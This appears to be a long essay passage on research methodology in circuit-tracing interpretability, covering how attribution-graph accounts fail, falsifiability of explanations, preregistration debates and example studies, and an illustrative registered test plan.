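| Case | What was wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | an added rule about the missing digit | the original team ran a matching intervention |
| Greater-than in GPT-2 small | labels of some features | another team varied the starting year |
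| Copenhagen and Denmark | possibly a missing loop | the original team compared two transcoders |
| MIT License | possibly the whole mechanism | another team compared two transcoders, then steered |
| Multiple choice and "Aunt Sally" | the deciding step was missing | the original team saw the gap, and a later Anthropic study filled it |
| Banana and "18+5=23" | probably the whole expected mechanism | attention tracing found no sign of it |
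| Line breaks | the number of separate parts | the same team studied the geometry |

Anthropic researchers found most of these contradictions by examining their own method. This speaks well of their candour, but it also means that the list depends on what one group chose to check and publish. Lindsey and colleagues got no satisfying insight on many prompts, and for most of those there was no account to contradict later.

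The share of published accounts reported as failures can be far lower than the share of accounts that are false. Suppose analysts build 100 accounts, of which 30 are false. Their tests catch half of the false accounts and wrongly reject none of the true ones, so 15 fail and 85 pass. If the analysts publish all 85 that passed and three that failed, readers see a failure rate of 3.4%, although 30% of the original accounts were false and 15 of those were published as successes. These numbers are invented, and others would give a different gap, but readers can't work out the real share from the published rate without knowing how many accounts the analysts tried and how good their tests were.

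Some of the evidence may overstate how often circuit accounts fail. Olah designed his toy model to produce a false feature, and the research sprint's Boolean network was designed to expose a shortcut. These examples prove that such failures are possible but don't show how common they are. Ameisen and colleagues chose the Copenhagen prompt to illustrate a difference between two kinds of transcoder, which may agree on most prompts.

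To estimate how often circuit accounts are false, we need a set of cases chosen before anyone knows the outcomes. Among the Anthropic case studies, the 25 randomly chosen poems come closest to this. The model failed to end its line with the planted word in 30% of them, but that is how often the intervention failed rather than how often an account was false.

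## Is flexible analysis a fault in exploratory research?

Analysts make many open choices when they build accounts from attribution graphs, and several of these accounts have turned out to be partly wrong. One reply is that neither fact is a fault, because the graphs are meant to suggest hypotheses. On this view, a hypothesis can come from anywhere, including a diagram that somebody pruned and grouped by eye, as long as somebody then tests it.

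Ameisen and colleagues mostly use their graphs this way. A graph suggests that feature A activates feature B, which makes some token more likely, and they then have to confirm this with an intervention. They see a main benefit of the method in being able to explore a graph without starting from a hypothesis. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* makes a similar case for a related tool. Replacing a model's activations one at a time to find which ones matter takes a separate run for each. Nanda instead uses gradients to estimate all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, and calls this a "useful but flawed exploratory technique" that supplies hypotheses for more rigorous methods.

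A researcher can check any estimate from Nanda's tool by running the slow measurement, because both concern the same quantity. An attribution graph has no equivalent measurement to check it against. An analyst interprets it in words like "planning", and somebody has to decide which experiment would test that interpretation. The defence of flexible analysis therefore covers the choices that lead up to a hypothesis, but not the choice of steering factor, layers or pass criterion when testing it.

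### Why a new field might look before it tests

The fullest version of the defence is Anthropic's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), a note by Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn. They argue that researchers in mature fields can test one hypothesis against another because they already know the candidates. Physicists can design an experiment to test general relativity against a rival theory of gravity. But a nineteenth-century physicist who listed explanations for the sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether features are the right unit of analysis, so they first have to work out which hypotheses to consider.

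Olah and Jermyn add that a single number gives too little guidance for this and can mislead. One example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different when plotted. In an example from their own group, a new training penalty for finding features looked promising on summary statistics, and the researchers discovered that they had been misled only when they inspected the features.

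This is a good argument against trusting a metric too early, since intervention scores sometimes rank a worse circuit above a better one. It is a weaker argument against stating expectations in advance, because a qualitative prediction such as "the model will answer Sacramento" needs no summary statistic and can still turn out to be false.

### Does rich structure rule out chance?

Olah and Jermyn propose the *signal of structure* in place of statistical significance. This is a pattern so detailed that it must reflect something in the object, rather than noise or an artefact of the measurement, even if nobody yet knows what. Their example is Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawing of cells under a microscope. They say the drawing would be just as convincing if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of dull things and never reported them.

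Whether selection matters depends on how unlikely the pattern is. If a pattern has probability p of appearing by chance in one look, the probability of seeing it at least once in N looks is at most N × p. For a one-in-a-billion pattern and a thousand looks, that is at most one in a million, so the selection is harmless. For a one-in-a-thousand pattern and a thousand independent looks, the probability is 63%. A thousand looks is realistic, since Patel and colleagues built that many graphs to find the two they presented.

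Some results in circuit tracing are as striking as Hooke's cells. Ameisen and colleagues plotted their addition features on a 100-by-100 grid of sums, and the plots show clean diagonal stripes and regular lattices. An ideal "6 + 9" feature would fire on exactly the 100 squares where the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. There are about 6.5 × 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 squares out of 10,000, so no feasible search would find that lattice by chance. Nikankin and colleagues had found similar patterns in a model's own neurons, which suggests that the patterns are not artifacts of the transcoder.

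A supernode diagram contains much less structure. It may have five boxes and a few arrows, and the analyst drew the boxes and chose their labels.

A pattern can also come from something other than chance or what the network learned. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, can look richly structured. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a study by Adebayo and colleagues, who randomized all of a network's weights and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and their structure came from the image. Olah and Jermyn make the same exception for saliency maps and ask researchers to check every possible source of a pattern.

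The prompt is one source of structure in an attribution graph. The acronym graph has a main path for each of three words in the prompt, but a model that processes those words will probably have features active on each, so the three-part layout is weak evidence about how the model works. The prompt does not explain why the next features on each path promote that word's initial in the right position, so this part of the structure is informative. A comparison with random networks would show how much of the remaining structure is also informative.

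### Is falsifiability a condition of a valid explanation?

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* (2020) that research on circuits could meet the ordinary standards of natural science. They studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and held that claims about small circuits are "very much falsifiable", because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

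Olah and colleagues' most demanding test concerned neurons that respond to curves. They wrote down how they thought earlier neurons combine to detect a curve, set all the weights by hand to follow that description, and found that the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. An account that left out something essential would have produced detectors that did not work. However, each claim covers only a tiny part of the network. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about circuits.

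This defence applies only partly to attribution graphs. Unlike the weights in InceptionV1, the weights between transcoder features belong to the replacement model rather than the model itself. Many of them have no effect on behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many led to features with no clear connection to games. Two features that never fire together can still have a large weight between them.

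Ameisen and colleagues therefore reweighted the connections between features by how strongly the features are active together, and more of the top connections made sense. They caution that the new ranking handles inhibition poorly and relies so heavily on these activity statistics that some extremely small weights rank high. An analyst who wants to predict behaviour from the weights must first decide which weights count, and again bases that decision partly on how readable the result is.

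*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of a mechanistic explanation. A valid explanation must also concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, and give a continuous causal chain from cause to result. But falsifiability does not determine which of two valid explanations to prefer. The paper cites two studies of the same algorithmic task that produced apparently valid explanations with incompatible mechanisms.

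One of several further virtues suggested for choosing between explanations is *precision*, the degree to which an explanation concentrates its predictions on a few outcomes. Suppose one account of the Dallas prompt implies only that swapping Texas features for California ones will produce another state capital, with equal probability for each of the 49. A rival account gives "Sacramento" 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 48. If the model answers "Sacramento", the result favors the rival account by a factor of 44. If it answers "Albany", the result favors the first account by a factor of about ten. The more precise account gains more support from a correct prediction because it gave that outcome a higher probability, which left less for the others.

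Another virtue of an explanation is being *hard to vary*, which means that no small edit raises its score. The score is the logarithm of the probability the explanation gives to the data, minus a measure of its complexity. For example, the rule that Claude doubles the surviving digit in 36 + 59 fitted the answer 98 but not the answer 91. An analyst could rescue it by adding "except that the answer is one lower when the 9 is missing". If the original rule gave 91 a probability of one in ten, an exception that made 91 certain would improve the fit by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Writing down the exception takes far more than 3.3 bits, so the score falls and the analyst should drop the rule instead of patching it.

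The researcher must also choose how the score measures complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three kinds of measure: the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They note that different measures may rank explanations differently. The number of entities in the human diagram for the Dallas prompt is five if one counts supernodes and 21 if one counts features.

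### Untestable or merely untested?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could help evaluate models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A predictive claim would identify the kinds of input on which a model will fail, so developers could fix the problem before release. Lee and colleagues say that a falsifiable claim about the cause of a fault needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure, and that many current claims fall short.

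Part of Lee and colleagues' evidence points to a fault other than unfalsifiability. They say causal interpretations often fail to be falsifiable, and cite interventions that work on some inputs but not on similar ones, as well as a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text and that failed to generalise to web text. But a claim that a feature controls refusal in general is false if the feature does not do so on web text. By Lee and colleagues' own definition, a claim that a targeted test can prove wrong is falsifiable.

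Critics of circuit tracing often run together the complaint that nobody could test an account and the complaint that nobody did. The two have different remedies:

- The suggestion that "National" affects the acronym by shaping attention patterns is testable but untested. The attention tracing that Kamath and colleagues developed later offers a way to check it, so the remedy is an experiment.
- The claim that Claude plans its rhymes, except where it improvises or the transcoder misses the plan, is untestable as a claim about any poem in which no plan appears. More experiments of the same kind will not help. Somebody has to rewrite the claim, for example by stating the share of poems in which a plan should be detectable.
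- The claim that one feature directly excites another is testable in principle, but constrained patching will confirm it whatever the original model does if the patched layers run right up to the second feature's layer. The account looks tested and is not.

An exploratory study can leave its account untested, provided that the author presents it as a hypothesis. The account still has to be testable, because its purpose is to give other researchers something to test.

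### Can anyone refute a label like "known entity"?

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that, outside arithmetic, they are merging many different roles into broad categories such as "unknown entity". Such a label is hard to refute because "known" can mean that the model has seen the name often, recognises it as a person's name, or can answer questions about the person. If a "known entity" feature fires on an obscure politician, an analyst can say that the model must have seen the name somewhere.

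Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a vague hypothesis in steps. They start with the claim that neurons selective for particular features are "the foundation" of a network's function, which no experiment could contradict because "foundation" has no clear meaning. The same steps can be applied to the claim that features for familiar people switch off Claude's "can't answer" features.

| Strength | Leavitt and Morcos's example | Equivalent for "known entity" |
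|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function | Known-entity features are central to how the model decides whether to answer |
| Weak | Selective neurons exist | Some features fire on the names of famous people |
| Average | Removing selective neurons lowers accuracy | Suppressing the features makes the model decline a question about Michael Jordan |
| Strong | The loss is proportional to selectivity; if the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, removing those does more damage | Refusals rise with the degree of suppression; if the features only register common names, they also fire on a common name about which the model knows nothing |

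Only the strong version tests the account against a rival. Lee and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine form for "doctor". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the labels "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well, but only "doctor" suggests that the model is biased. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a male teacher would distinguish the two labels.

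A label can be refuted once the analyst gives a rule for deciding whether it applies to any new input. The rule for "sum ends in 5" is obvious, which let Ameisen and colleagues catch their mistake. For "known entity", an analyst could count a person as known if the model answers at least eight of ten factual questions about them correctly, then check whether the features fire only on known people.

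### Does subjectivity go all the way down?

A more radical argument is that better tests cannot remove the analyst's judgement, because somebody has to define the variables before any causal test. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this point about obesity in 2016. To say whether obesity causes death, researchers must specify how a person's weight would change, over what period and by what means, and the question changes with each specification. Similarly, a claim that a feature makes a model "helpful" depends on what counts as helpful. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if there is no limit on how they match the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. Researchers must also use judgement to choose the limits that prevent this.

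People who accept this argument still think research is worthwhile. They recommend describing each variable in plain language, using a language model to judge whether a text fits the description, having people check a sample of the judgements, and publishing the whole labelling procedure with the code. A critic who disagrees with the definition of "helpful" can then revise it and see whether the results change.

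The recommendation is sound, although agreement between a language model and a human checker would show only that they share an interpretation. The argument shows only that someone must choose the variables before the test, and some choices predict better than others. Birardi and Paulo's labeled supernodes redirected a model's answers far more often than random groups of features did, and the model's answers did not depend on what anyone thought of the groups. Interventions can show that a grouping is useless, but deciding whether "Texas" is the right word for a useful group still takes human judgement, aided by tests on new inputs.

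### Do exploratory researchers owe a count of dropped hypotheses?

Whether flexible analysis is a fault depends on the claim. Hooke needed only one good specimen to show that cells exist, however many other things he had looked at. He would have needed to report the others if he had claimed that most materials are made of cells. Likewise, a well-tested account of one rhyming couplet can show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans ahead, whatever the researchers discarded. They would need to report how many cases they examined to say how often it does.

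Ameisen and colleagues write that a method's power is ultimately "the degree to which it produces valid hypotheses about model behaviors". Readers cannot judge that without knowing how many invalid hypotheses it also produces. Lindsey and colleagues report how often their graphs gave satisfying insight, but not how many of the resulting hypotheses failed when tested by intervention.

The number of hypotheses tested also affects how strongly a successful test supports a hypothesis. Suppose that one in five hypotheses suggested by the graphs is true, and that interventions confirm every true hypothesis and 20% of the false ones. For each true hypothesis that passes, an average of 0.8 false ones also pass, so only 56% of those that pass are true. If half of the hypotheses were true, the figure would be 83%. The experiments are identical in both cases, so a reader who sees only the successes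 cannot tell which case applies.

Counting every hunch is impractical, because an analyst browsing a graph may form and drop dozens in an hour. It would mostly be enough to report how many prompts the researchers traced, how many explanations they tested by intervention, and how many of those explanations failed.

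## What would preregistration look like for circuit tracing?

In *preregistration*, researchers write down what they will do and what they expect to find before running a study, and store the plan somewhere that timestamps it. Without this record, readers usually have to rely on the researchers' memory of which choices they made after seeing a result.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces modern preregistration to parapsychology. In 1974 Martin Johnson, an editor of the new *European Journal of Parapsychology*, introduced a policy under which experimenters would define their problem, hypotheses and experiments before starting. Preregistration is now widely used in medicine and psychology but rare in natural language processing (NLP).

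According to van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, researchers usually enter the plan on a website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted. The AsPredicted form asks for:

- whether any data exist already;
- the main hypothesis;
- what the researchers will measure, and how;
- the conditions they will compare;
- the exact analyses;
- the rules for excluding observations;
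- the number of observations, or the rule that decides it.

These answers would have removed most of the freedom in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues. Researchers can still depart from the plan if they report each change and the reason for it.

Researchers need not register exploratory work. They can turn the patterns they find into hypotheses and register the study that tests them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also suggest questions for error analysis, in which people read a system's mistakes and sort them into kinds. Reading an attribution graph is similar, so researchers could answer the same questions in advance: what they expect to find, how they will choose the examples, how many people will judge them, and whether the list of categories is fixed.

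### The debate in language research

Van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the main archive of NLP papers for mentions of preregistration and found four papers, two of which shared a preregistration of their own. They argue for going further, with *registered reports*, in which reviewers judge the plan before the study begins. A journal that accepts the plan agrees to publish the results whether they are positive or negative.

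Søgaard and colleagues present the case for and against preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours it, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart's most serious objection concerns timing. A clinical trial has an obvious deadline for registering, just before the first patient is treated, but in language research the data usually exist already and experiments are quick. Socart imagines Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain injuries. Hippocrates suspects that the heart is the seat of compassion and the brain the seat of reason, sees from the soldiers that only the second idea fits, and registers only that one, already knowing the result.

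Zeny replies that researchers should register before they collect the data. Socart answers that this allows only one registered study per dataset, and that few NLP papers introduce a new dataset. Zeny would welcome more new test sets. Collecting new data is easier in circuit tracing than in most language research, because an analyst can write new prompts in minutes.

Socart also worries that preregistration would favour safe questions. He cites a study of how a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages, whose researchers could hardly have known in advance which differences between languages would matter. Zeny says that such work is exploratory and doesn't need to be registered. Socart replies that supervisors will steer students towards confirmatory work if registered papers gain more prestige. That would harm a field as young as circuit tracing, where researchers still disagree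 about what to measure.

In another of Socart's examples, two researchers expect the same training technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that a different technique wins, and publishes this as if she had expected it. Bob keeps looking for datasets until his favourite wins. Socart thinks Ann's freedom to change her story keeps her from doing what Bob does. Zeny would let her publish the finding but have her call it exploratory. The same rule would suit Anthropic's work on rhyme, where the team expected improvisation and found what looked like planning. They could report the surprise as exploratory and preregister the tests of the planning account.

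Gelman and Loken described the problem of "forking paths" that preregistration is supposed to prevent, but they doubted that preregistration would work for most of their own projects, because they had formed their most important hypotheses by looking at data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues report that Gelman and Loken recommend following a positive result with a preregistered replication on new data where feasible, as it usually is in circuit tracing.

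### Four studies that fixed their tests first

In 2026, several interpretability researchers set numerical pass marks or predictions before their main analysis. The four studies below did not study attribution graphs. Jacopin's registered rhyme experiments come closer because they steered transcoder features, but they did not use graphs either.

| Study | What the researchers fixed | Record | Outcome |
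|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 29 scored predictions across five models, with layers, test cases and pass marks | six plans in git, a version-control program | 23 met, 5 near misses, 1 miss |
| Li and Sreedhar | 42 predictions and seven failure conditions | a tagged plan in git, with dated amendments | 22 passed, 12 failed, 8 without a verdict; 2 failure conditions met |
| Mahale | the grid of settings, the program that writes the statements, and the decision rules | a tagged plan in git, with a dated list of deviations | two hypotheses supported, one rejected |
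| McCann | four pass marks for explaining a small network | by the paper's account, set before the analysis | one missed; the other three passed automatically in one network and failed between networks |

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied why language models write a single wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation. They used 1,000 cases to find the layers that write the sign and a direction in the model's activations that separates minus from plus. They then tested both on 2,253 new cases. Before running the new cases on each model, they committed to the cases, the layers, six predictions, and pass marks for nearly all the predictions. They predicted that removing the minus direction would change the sign in most models, but in at most 10% of cases in Phi-4, a Microsoft model. In Phi-4, it changed the sign in 6 of 145 cases (4%).

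The researchers lost some results by keeping to their frozen plans. In Gemma-3-27B, they had committed to layers 55 and 58, but the effects in the new cases were strongest at layers 58 and 60. They scored the prediction at the committed layers anyway and recorded four near misses. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the separation they predicted at layers 75 and 78 appeared only at layer 79, so they counted it as a miss.

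Because the pass marks are explicit, a reader can also dispute the total. The 23 successes include a steering test on Llama that the researchers label exploratory because they added it after freezing the plan. They also include a Phi-4 prediction that passed on one task and narrowly missed on the other (92.2% against a mark of 95%). It counts as a success because the plan for Phi-4 pooled the two tasks, while a similar split in Mistral's results counts as a near miss. Without the exploratory test, and with both splits counted as near misses, the score is 21 of 28. The main text and the appendix also differ on how the researchers chose layers 58 and 60 in Gemma. The main text attributes the choice to the first batch of cases, and the appendix attributes it to the new cases. The dated files should show which is right.

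Most of these are predictions that a pattern from the first batch will repeat on new problems of the same kind. They are less risky than predicting a new behaviour, but testing them rules out an explanation that fits only the cases that suggested it.

### Failure conditions that are too hard to meet

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models that learned a grammatical rule and then lost it. By step 925 of training, one model reliably continued prompts such as "Sue cried because" with "she" instead of the more common "he". By step 3,500 it almost never did, although the training text still contained the evidence for the rule. They predicted which rules would survive and whether editing the training text could destroy or restore them.

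They allowed a third outcome besides pass and fail. For example, they gave no verdict on an experiment if the edit to the training text also damaged unrelated abilities. They applied this rule even to an experiment that would otherwise have counted in their favour. A circuit tracer could do the same when a steering factor is so large that the model stops producing sensible text.

Li and Sreedhar also wrote separate conditions that would refute a whole account. These show how a failure condition can be too lenient, protecting a theory from most of the results that ought to count against it. One theory held that a rule survives when its evidence in the training text outweighs the evidence for a competing pattern. Both of its specific predictions about the ranking of rules failed. But the theory would be refuted only if the two least-supported kinds of rule survived while the two best-supported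 disappeared, which is nearly the reverse of the theory. This did not happen, and Li and Sreedhar conclude that the qualitative account survives.

Li and Sreedhar found gaps in their plan too. When scoring the results, they still had to decide how large a change counted as "within noise", and they chose 0.05 before computing the verdicts. They reported a prediction that failed by 0.008 as a failure.

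### Registered tests that prove little

Mahale drafted an abstract for each possible direction of the result before the main run, so that neither direction could later appear as a surprise. An append-only file lists every departure from the plan, with its date and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result.

One of Mahale's registered hypotheses was that statements derived from different circuits would disagree more often than the circuits themselves did on individual prompts, by at least 10 percentage points. The rates were 73.2% and 39.7%, so the hypothesis passed. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the gap fell short of 10 points at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those it was negative. Most of the original gap came from mixing circuits of very different sizes in the registered test. Mahale reports both results and says that the first would mislead on its own.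 Preregistration prevented Mahale from replacing the test, but it didn't ensure that the test was a good one.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows how a strict pass mark can become a weak test. McCann tried to explain every weight of a two-layer, 104,448-parameter network that checks bracket sequences. One requirement was a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of replacing each part's activation with its average.

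The first predictor was attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate that Nanda calls useful but flawed. Across five trained networks, its correlation with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann replaced it with *integrated gradients*, which adds up the gradient at 32 points on a straight line from the average activation to the actual one. Adding up a function's slopes between two points gives the change in its value, so this method calculates the measured effect in another way. The correlation rose above 0.9995 on every network, and would have whether or not McCann understood the mechanism.

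McCann's explanation also changed form. McCann originally planned to write a program by hand and compare the network's weights with it. The final explanation was instead a cleaned-up copy of the trained network, with notes on what each part does, so the weights matched automatically. McCann acknowledges that these automatic passes are not evidence about the mechanism. The one remaining test, of how closely the network follows the ideal algorithm, missed its target by a factor of 1.74. In the stricter tests, which compared independently trained networks, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

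A circuit tracer could make the same mistake without changing anything, by registering a direct effect that constrained patching is bound to confirm. For each prediction, a plan should therefore specify which possible result from the original model would count as a failure.

### Disclosing assumptions and testing circuits

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to disclose their *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which an experimental result singles out the mechanism that the researchers claim. Economists already state such assumptions when they claim that a policy caused an outcome. Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to do five things:

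1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions.
4. Test at least one of them.
5. Explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

For the swap of Texas features for California ones, the list would include at least the assumptions that the transcoder's features correspond to steps in the original model, that freezing the attention patterns does not change the answer, and that the California features represent the state without directly promoting "Sacramento". Asking for the state's largest city instead of its capital would test the third assumption.

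Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions and none tested whether its causal claim was false, although three included a partial check. They chose the papers themselves, and one person coded them. Their larger sample of 30 papers adds little because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and a section on assumptions would normally be in the main text. Their argument does not depend on these counts, since a causal claim needs assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs.

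In 2024, Shi and colleagues used hypothesis tests to check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has parts it does not need. When researchers share criteria like these, they have fewer choices to make after seeing the result. Lan and colleagues, whom Mahale cites, propose ongoing collaborative review. They describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly right but impossible to compare.

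Mahale's own proposal requires each explanation to come with a measure of its support:

1. List the analysis settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each.
2. Publish the program that turns a result into a statement. It must be ordinary code, because a language model would add variation of its own.
3. Run every combination and calculate the share that gives the most common statement.
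4. Accept the statement only if that share reaches a stated level, such as 80%.
5. Report how many combinations gave no result, and whether any overall figure hides differences between groups.

If 17 of 20 settings put a "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin", the account has 85% support, which passes an 80% threshold but fails a 90% one. Nobody has to decide which setting is correct. But the person who writes the list can leave out awkward settings, and Mahale's list omitted a defensible ablation method because the software did not include it. All the settings can also share a limitation, such as frozen attention.

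### A plan for one attribution-graph study

The plan below is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Suppose an open model, given a city, correctly names both the capital and the largest city of that city's state, for 30 states where the two differ. After exploring some graphs, an analyst thinks the model first identifies the state and then uses it to answer either question.

The test is the cleaner version of the Texas swap suggested earlier, in which the correct answer is the state's largest city. With California's features swapped into the Dallas prompt, the account predicts "Los Angeles", while a rival account, in which state features simply promote the capital's name, predicts "Sacramento". A model that relies on a memorised link from "Dallas" would still output "Houston".

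| Part of the plan | What the analyst commits to |
|---|---|
| Model and graph | one version of the model and transcoder; pruning thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges |
| Prompts | 10 states for exploration and 20 held out, by a random draw; each held-out state receives another's features once |
| Labels | a program calls a feature a "state" feature if it fires on at least four of five set sentences about that state and on none of five about others |
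| Strength | multiply the original state's features by −1 and add the new state's at twice their usual activation; no other strengths |
| Layers | the range that worked best on the exploration states, unchanged for every held-out state |
| Knock-on effect | in a separate test, reversing the city's features weakens the answer's features by more than a stated amount |
| Control | 99 random sets of features for each swap, matched in number, layer and activation, with the same strength and layers |
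| Pass | at least 12 of 20 swaps give the city that the account names, more than any of the 99 rounds of random swaps |
| Failure | 7 or fewer do, or the new state's capital appears more often than its largest city |
| No verdict | steering changes the answers to more than one in ten unrelated questions |

If a result falls between the pass mark and the failure mark, the analyst reports it as unresolved. The analyst can build as many graphs and try as many strengths as seems useful on the exploration states, because those results do not count towards the verdict. The layer range and strength come from that search, so any part of their effect that was due to luck should disappear on the held-out states.

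The size of the knock-on effect needs the most care. In the earlier example with features A, B and C, C's input falls by 1.3 if the original model has the intermediate step and by 0.4 if it does not. The analyst could set the threshold halfway between these values, at 0.85, and calculate the corresponding midpoint for each held-out prompt from that prompt's graph. Patching must end at an early enough layer for the original model's MLPs to produce the effect.

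The pass mark of 12 balances the risk of rejecting a true account against the risk of accepting a false one. If the account is true and swaps work 70% of the time, the analyst will reach at least 12 of 20 about 89% of the time, assuming the states behave independently. If the account is false and a swap produces the right city 20% of the time for other reasons, the analyst will reach 12 about once in 10,000 attempts. A stricter mark of 16 would reject the true account about three times in four.

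### Could an analyst run the test first?

An analyst could run all 20 swaps on a small model in minutes, see the results and then write the plan. Drawing the pairs of states at random after registration would not prevent this, because the analyst could run all 380 possible ordered pairs (20 × 19) beforehand.

A better safeguard is to have someone else write the held-out prompts after the plan is public, perhaps with countries instead of states. The analyst could promise to repeat the test on a model its developer has not yet released. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept that no system stops a determined cheat, who could also register several plans and reveal only the successful one. But honest researchers also fool themselves, as Simmons and colleagues found, and writing down a pass mark beforehand helps them even if nobody else checks the date.

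The date on a Git commit can be weak evidence, because Git takes it from the author's own computer, and the author can change it or rewrite the history before publishing. Each commit also has an identifier calculated from its contents, so anyone with the identifier can check that the plan is unchanged. Researchers can post the identifier on a public registry before the run, so that the registry supplies the date. Agarwal and colleagues say they uploaded each plan before the matching run, which is good practice, but it convinces outsiders only if they can see when the upload arrived.

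A more fundamental objection is that nobody can list in advance the features that will appear in a graph for a new prompt. The plan can specify a rule for recognising them, as in the table, but the rule may miss an important feature that works in an unfamiliar way. The Gemma result shows a similar problem, because the best layers were not the ones the researchers had committed to. They kept the poor scores in the registered results and reported the stronger layers elsewhere, so readers could see both.

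Van Miltenburg and colleagues also cite critics who say that preregistration does not by itself improve theories, and they concede that much of NLP has effects without explanations. Parts of circuit tracing have the same problem. An analyst who cannot yet define a "known entity" feature would gain little by registering a prediction about one.

### What other checks can replace

Some of the protection is available without a registered plan.

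| Practice | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | an account that fits only the prompts the analyst studied | a steering strength or pass mark chosen after the held-out results |
| Blind labelling | labels that follow from the expected answer | a wrong mechanism built from correctly labeled features |
| Multiverse analysis | an account that depends on one setting | an error that all the settings share |
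| Preregistration | choices that change after the result | a test that a false account would pass |

Held-out prompts are easy to produce, but they become less useful as a test each time the analyst looks at the results and adjusts the explanation. Li and Sreedhar set aside three additional random seeds, trained models with them and left the results unread so that they could score two further predictions once. A circuit tracer could reserve a batch of prompts in the same way.

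In blind labelling, the person who names a feature sees the texts that activate it but not the prompt, the model's answer or the graph. Mixing in features from unrelated prompts would show whether the labeller applies a label such as "Texas" too readily. Blind labelling avoids the circularity of naming a feature after its neighbours in the graph, but it also withholds useful information. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled many addition features when they relied on text examples alone. Blind labels therefore need to be tested on new inputs before the analyst bases an explanation on them.

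Readers can check a multiverse analysis without trusting the date on anyone's plan. For the study of states, three pruning thresholds, two transcoders and two labelling rules would give 12 versions of each graph, and under Mahale's rule at 80% the "state" step would have to appear in at least 10 of them. Other researchers could run this analysis years later if the model and its transcoders are public. They can't run it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the subject of the best-known circuit accounts, because they have no access to its activations. For closed models, a plan dated by an outside registry before the experiment would let readers compare the published test with the one planned.
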